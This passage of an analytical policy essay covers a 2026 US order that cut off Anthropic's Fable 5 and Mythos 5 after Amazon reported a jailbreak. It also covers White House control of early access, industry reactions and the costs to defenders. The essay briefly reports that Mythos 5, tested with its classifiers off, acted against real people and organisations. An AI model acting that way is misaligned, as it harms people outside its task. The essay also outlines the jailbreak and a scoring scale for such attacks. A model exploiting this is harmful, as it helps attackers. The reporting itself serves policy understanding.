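Business customers made this harder. One account can serve thousands of employees, and some companies build a model into products whose users never deal with the developer. Anthropic would have had to ask those companies on a Friday evening to check every employee and user.

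Even a good nationality check would have left a lot of legal risk. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and the check wrongly admitted one in every thousand, 100,000 people would still have been able to use the model without a licence. Shutting everyone out was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

The government wanted Anthropic to repair a safeguard, but the ban on the company's foreign employees kept some of the staff who might have repaired it from using the model. The letter of 26 June lifted this restriction for Mythos 5.

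That letter also largely solved the identity problem, because it listed organisations and covered their foreign employees. Anthropic can confirm that a customer is a particular bank much more easily than it can check every employee's nationality. Listing approved customers works for 100 institutions but not for a public product, so Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether.

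The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That is true of published weights, but Anthropic shut off two hosted models worldwide within hours, although it could not shut them off only for foreigners.

### Who chose the partners

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who got early access to their most capable models, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak, a similar programme for its cybersecurity model. On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had taken over these decisions. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

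Three days earlier the White House had launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's source expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models. The June executive order had described a much smaller role for a clearinghouse.

A White House official denied CNBC's account, saying that the government did not approve releases by private companies and that companies took part in its tests voluntarily. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* reports a fuller version of the denial, in which the official also said that the companies still decided the timing and scope of releases.

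The denial is narrow, because a government can choose a model's early users without approving its general release. The government plainly chose the early users of Mythos 5, since Anthropic needed a licence to supply anyone outside Lutnick's annex. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean it asked for approval or just sent a list. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, described the partners as government-approved. The main evidence on releases after July comes from CNBC's two sources.

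Kessler's testimony also makes it harder to call the arrangement voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that agrees after hearing this may be acting partly out of fear of an order.

The later record does not show who makes the decisions. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the trusted partner programme and said membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it attributed the model's stronger safeguards to the company's own rules, so a cautious release does not by itself show that officials picked the customers.

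Some members of Congress want to move these decisions to a civilian-led federal framework for overseeing frontier models, which the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, wants a civilian agency to do this work so that it can be "seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

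### Access first, then limits

Approving partners combines government access with limits on proliferation. Officials test a model and then influence who else gets it before the public. In principle, test results help officials judge which models are worth delaying, and the threat of a delay gives companies a reason to submit their models.

The Clinton administration made a similar trade in 1996, offering encryption companies export licences in return for promises of key recovery. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 were much less intrusive for its customers. The company offered officials earlier access to models and safeguards, engineers to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It also promised to show officials its misuse reports before publication. The order may have produced some of these concessions. But Anthropic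 had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so officials might have obtained much of this without the order.

Early access did not lead to a consistent decision. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch, and Commerce restricted it three days after the launch. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the department's body for such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". These statements could both be true if officials thought even a small gap was too dangerous in a model this capable. Outsiders would need to see the assessment to know whether officials reasoned this way.

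The government also acted on a report from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models but also develops competing ones. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Whatever Amazon's motives were, officials need a way to judge such reports before they take a product off the market.

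Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting one. Their proposed scale scores a jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on added ability because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws.

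### Reactions at home and abroad

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 100 security executives and experts signed it within days, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories feared that the order would help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026).

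The signatories argued that Amazon's method only made Fable 5 check code for flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes them calling models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

The dispute centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Defenders use them to decide what to repair first and to test repairs, but an attacker can use the same program as a starting point. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, thought no fix could block such work without making the model less useful to defenders. If developers expect punishment for this ability, they may remove it from future models, and defenders would lose a tool that attackers could still get elsewhere.

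Stamos distinguished the models by a different ability, turning proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the Mythos models could do this. Fable 5 could not take the whole Linux kernel and find every security flaw in it, he added, and Amazon had not claimed otherwise. That distinction would support tight limits on Mythos 5 and a public release of Fable 5, which was Anthropic's policy before the order.

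Civil liberties groups objected to the concentration of power. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, warned of a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology", as Combs reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on economic grounds, arguing that America had set out to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and would abandon that strategy at its peril, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

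Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law, and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt almost every new frontier model.

Allied governments had lost access through no fault of their own. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. RUSI reported that European leaders met Trump and AI executives including Amodei at the G7 summit in France, but did not discuss the order. The first exemptions covered only US organisations, although Glasswing had foreign partners. American officials had worried that one of these partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

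RUSI expects the cut-off to strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computers that a foreign government cannot switch off. The European Commission has proposed a package of laws and programmes for this purpose, and British defence companies including BAE Systems have joined a project to build a national model. Projects of this size take longer than a few weeks to prepare, so the order probably strengthened the case for them rather than causing them.

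A State Department representative defended the administration's actions, telling Combs that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive". A Commerce spokesman emphasised how quickly the department had resolved its concerns. There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating later, because the government can lift a restriction after two weeks but cannot recover stolen data. This argument supports a short pause better than it supports a worldwide order with no published test for ending it.

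### Harm averted and work lost

Nobody has publicly shown that the order prevented an attack. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify them. Every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker Claude model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but Stamos had reached a similar view after speaking to technical staff involved in the dispute.

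The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. The members of Congress asked for its technical evaluations and asked whether it had tested other models in the same way. Mythos 5 was also a more serious concern than the jailbreak suggests. When UK AISI tested the model that July with its classifiers switched off, it acted against real people and organisations. But Amazon's report was about Fable 5, and it gave no reason to think that criminals had gained access to Mythos 5.

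The talks led Anthropic to train a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The security gain is probably small, because the service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws.

Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days and to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. They could still use older models, so the loss was greatest for work that only Mythos 5 could do. Axios reported that the shutdown had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies, but it did not say how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

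The formula for months of exposure gives a rough estimate of the harm the order may have done. In the formula's starting case, systems are exposed for four months, and losing half a month of repair work raises this to four and a half. If the order also delayed attackers by half a month, exposure would stay at four. With the flaws in Amazon's report, the order probably did not delay attackers, because they could use other models. But it might have delayed an attacker who was about to gain access to Mythos 5, for example through a careless partner.

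There is even less evidence on whether customers turned to foreign open-weight models. They had a reason to, since the US government can't switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers. RUSI predicted such a shift but gave no figures for use before and after the order. Some of its examples predate the order, such as Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February.

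Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July, and it matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks took this as a warning. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. The British and American institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best US models at hacking, so it was a weaker substitute for defenders than that benchmark suggested. Its launch also makes the effect of the order hard to measure, because customers who switched to it later that summer may have done so because it was cheaper or better, rather than because of the order.
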